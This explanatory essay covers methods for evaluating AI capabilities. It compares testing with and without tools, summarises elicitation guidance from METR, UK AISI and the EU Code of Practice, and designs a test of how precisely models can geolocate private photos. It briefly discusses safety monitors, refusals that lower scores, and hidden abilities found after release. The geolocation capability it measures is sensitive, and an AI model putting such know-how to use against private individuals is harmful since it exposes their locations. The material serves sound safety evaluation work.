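Tests without tools are easier to repeat, because results with tools also depend on the crop function, the software in the container and the time limit. But no-tools results can still vary. Fable 5's no-tools scores on Chartography, for example, differed between the system card and the cookbook. Different companies may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. Evaluators can make tests with tools much easier to repeat by publishing their tools and container.

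Evaluations without tools also make it easier to tell what caused an improvement. When a no-tools score rises at a fixed reasoning budget, the model itself probably improved, rather than a tool such as the crop function. Testing both with and without tools keeps this benefit and provides more information. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the BenchCAD score rose by 0.061 without tools and by 0.168 with them, so a no-tools test alone would have missed most of the improvement.

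Testing a model without tools prevents it from looking up the answers, but evaluators can also prevent this while allowing cropping and code, as long as the container has no internet connection and doesn't hold the answers. The risk of leaked answers is therefore a reason to control search, but not to withhold cropping or code. A no-tools test also doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training.

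The most persuasive argument for testing without tools is cost. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically as a common way to assess it quickly. A run with code can cost several dollars per question, as Fable 5's runs on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles did. An evaluator can run the cheap test first and follow it with a fuller one if the score passes a threshold, as long as the threshold is low enough to allow for the missing tools. Treating a low score on the cheap test as proof that the fuller one is unnecessary is much riskier.

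### When a score with tools misleads

A score with tools can be too high if the model found the answer online, which the search controls described earlier are meant to prevent. It can also be too low if the model does worse with tools than without, because a sensible user would turn them off and get better results.

Restricting a model's tools can also lower its score. Alongside its photo test, Anthropic asked models to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, this time with a search tool. A monitor rejected any query that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post. The researchers also gave the models 185 pseudonyms with no posts, and no model did better than always guessing New York City, so the models evidently hadn't memorised the dataset.

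The best median error was 20.1 km and Sonnet 5's was 31.3 km, a much smaller spread than on photos. Anthropic suggests that its own restrictions, which were meant to prevent cheating and harm, may have limited the scores. It expects that the models would be more accurate with unrestricted search, permission to identify users and several rounds of research, and that these changes might separate the best models from the rest. Nobody has tested this, and the company says it wants to be cautious about whether and how to do so.

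Safeguards can lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at screenshots. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 finished 2.5 points behind Opus 5, a gap that three or four blocked tasks could produce. In other tests, a different model takes over when a safeguard intervenes. When Anthropic tested teams of agents on a programming benchmark, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of Fable 5.1's runs, but under 1% of all turns. Such scores describe the product well but are a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

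### What METR tells evaluators to do

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has example guidelines for dangerous-capability tests that call for elicitation with the best available tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model in a loop). At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context, so a test without tools doesn't meet the guidelines.

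METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Applied to images, its categories might look like this:

| Kind of failure | Example with images | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses to locate a photo, or a time limit cuts it off | Fixes it and reruns, or counts the run as a success |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may harm another | The model guesses a place it should have looked up | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, or treats it as spurious |
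| Real: no obvious fix | The model misreads a sharp, enlarged crop | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then lets it count |

METR gives an example of a spurious failure in which a model submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. Claude did something similar when it submitted a drawing of its maze route that crossed a hedge. A reminder to check the drawing might have helped, so part of the low maze score may reflect weak elicitation.

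Counting a refusal as a success makes little sense for geolocation, because a model that refuses might not have been able to identify the place. Repeating the test on the same photo with fewer safeguards gives a better indication of whether it could.

In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it calls its recommendations informed guesses. It estimates that an experienced small team could do the work within a month, and warns that misclassified failures can make the result too high or too low.

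### What the UK institute says about budgets

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also treats tools as part of elicitation. The techniques it lists include access to a command line, a Python interpreter and the internet, as well as better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It also says that elicitation experiments help put a model's capabilities in context, since malicious actors differ in skills, knowledge and computing resources.

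UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should report a curve of scores across budgets, and that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound. AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured by the time they take a skilled person, that the best models can complete with 80% success. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

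These results come from cyber tasks, and a larger budget doesn't help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The results on images fit this explanation. Fable 5 did no better on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles when it reasoned for longer without tools, but scores on BenchCAD rose substantially with more computation when the models could look at the part they had built. So even if longer reasoning doesn't raise a model's score without tools, it may still do so with them.

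The International Network's guidance also recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The guidance does not cover tests of tool-using agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

### What the EU code requires

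The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, defines elicitation as technical work that makes it possible to accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This definition is much closer to system performance than to unaided ability.

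The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that text, requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation in a full risk assessment, for example by adjusting tools and computing budgets. The elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do, and it must also match the model's expected use, including its access to tools. A company that sells a model with a crop tool would struggle to meet this standard if it tested the model only without tools. Evaluation teams should have enough computing budget for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower scores. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

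Companies can still run simpler, "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points during development, and these don't have to meet the full standard. The chapter also lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one if the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and meets other conditions. This reduces the company's obligations.

BenchCAD shows how that comparison could go wrong. Suppose CAD were a systemic risk and Fable 5 were the reference model. Opus 5 would pass without tools, scoring 0.010 below the reference, but with tools it would score 0.146 above it. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring companies to run the benchmarks under its rules for model evaluations, which include rules on elicitation.

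Companies must also add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* points out that researchers have sometimes uncovered hidden abilities long after a model's release, which is a good reason to have one. But a margin can't substitute for testing with tools, because the gain from tools varies widely between benchmarks. The margin would have to be 53 points to cover Opus 5 on Chartography and about 40 to cover Gemini 3.1 Pro on VisualNeedle, while on GDP.pdf the tools added between −0.3 and 4.4 points. A margin wide enough for charts would flag almost any model that reads documents. Margins are more useful as an allowance for what evaluators may have missed after giving the model good tools.

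None of this guidance is specific to images. The code's list of specified systemic risks covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, and does not mention locating people from photos.

### A test that answers both questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how precisely a new model can locate ordinary people's photos, and how much tools help. The test could use 1,000 photos that volunteers have never posted, with the location data removed. The evaluator would use 400 to develop prompts and tools and the other 600 for the final result. Each volunteer's photos would all go in the same group, so that pictures from one trip don't end up in both.

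The International Network suggests starting with a different split, using 70% to 80% of items for tuning, but adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the split. On a benchmark of 100 questions, this would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, and the standard error could be 9 points or more.

The same model would then answer under these conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What it helps to measure |
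|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The photo, with reasoning off if possible | First impression |
| Reasoning | The photo and a reasoning budget | Unaided ability |
| Tiles | The same, plus enlarged sections of the photo from the start | Gain from a better first view |
| Crop | The photo and a crop tool | Gain from choosing where to look |
| Code | A crop tool and a container with no internet | Gain from calculation and image processing |
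| Search | All the tools, plus text and reverse image search | System performance |

The tiles condition matters because much of the gain from cropping can come from showing the model a larger image, which needs no tool. The search condition should come last because a reverse image search sends the photo to an outside company, and the evaluator can no longer be sure the photo is private after that.

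Every condition except the direct answer would run at several token budgets, such as 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000, counting both image and text tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide a template for this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task, and recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets.

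In one condition, the model learned after each attempt whether it was right, and in another it learned only that its answer had been saved. The second condition suits geolocation better, because a person who doesn't know where a photo was taken can't tell the model whether its guesses are right. Such feedback would be useless on a multiple-choice test with four options, because any model could find the answer within four tries.

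**Corrupted observations.** On a random 150 of the final photos, the crop tool would return a different part of the picture from the one the model requested, and the search tool would return results for somebody else's photo. The model would have to answer when it reached its call limit, and the evaluator would interpret the results as cautiously as those of the random-crop test described earlier.

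The main runs would use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Repeating the search condition with the public version would show how much protection the safeguards give. The evaluator should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

**Uncertainty.** Because each photo appears in every condition, the evaluator can count how many answers the tools fix and how many they spoil. Suppose they fix 12 in 100 and spoil 7, a gain of 5 points. With *n* independent photos, the standard error of the gain is

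√((0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05²)/*n*)

With 100 photos, the error is 4.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With 600, the error is 1.8 points, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The true error would be somewhat larger if photos from the same trip share clues. Running the same photos again reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it can't replace testing more places.

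One pass over 600 photos would cost about $4,600 at the $7.63 per question that Fable 5 cost on the hardest puzzles, and all six conditions would cost about $27,000. These figures are probably overestimates for a single pass at one budget, since the conditions without tools are cheaper and most photos need less work than a tangle of ropes. Testing several budgets and repeating runs would raise the cost. The evaluator could save money by running the full range of budgets on only the 400 development photos, then using the chosen budget and one cheaper one on the rest.

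Someone can always try another prompt, so the evaluator should set a stopping rule before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance.

METR's rule is a good basis for deciding when to stop improving the test setup. The evaluator fixes every spurious failure on the development photos, then works on the other common failures. The evaluator stops when no major type of failure remains unaddressed, or when the five most important causes have been dealt with and new ones keep appearing. The evaluator could stop raising the reasoning budget after two successive fourfold increases that each add less than 2 points. If the money runs out first, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

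A second team would then get the development photos and ten working days to find a better set-up. If its set-up located an additional 6% of the final photos to within 1 km, the first team's safety margin should have been at least 6 percentage points.
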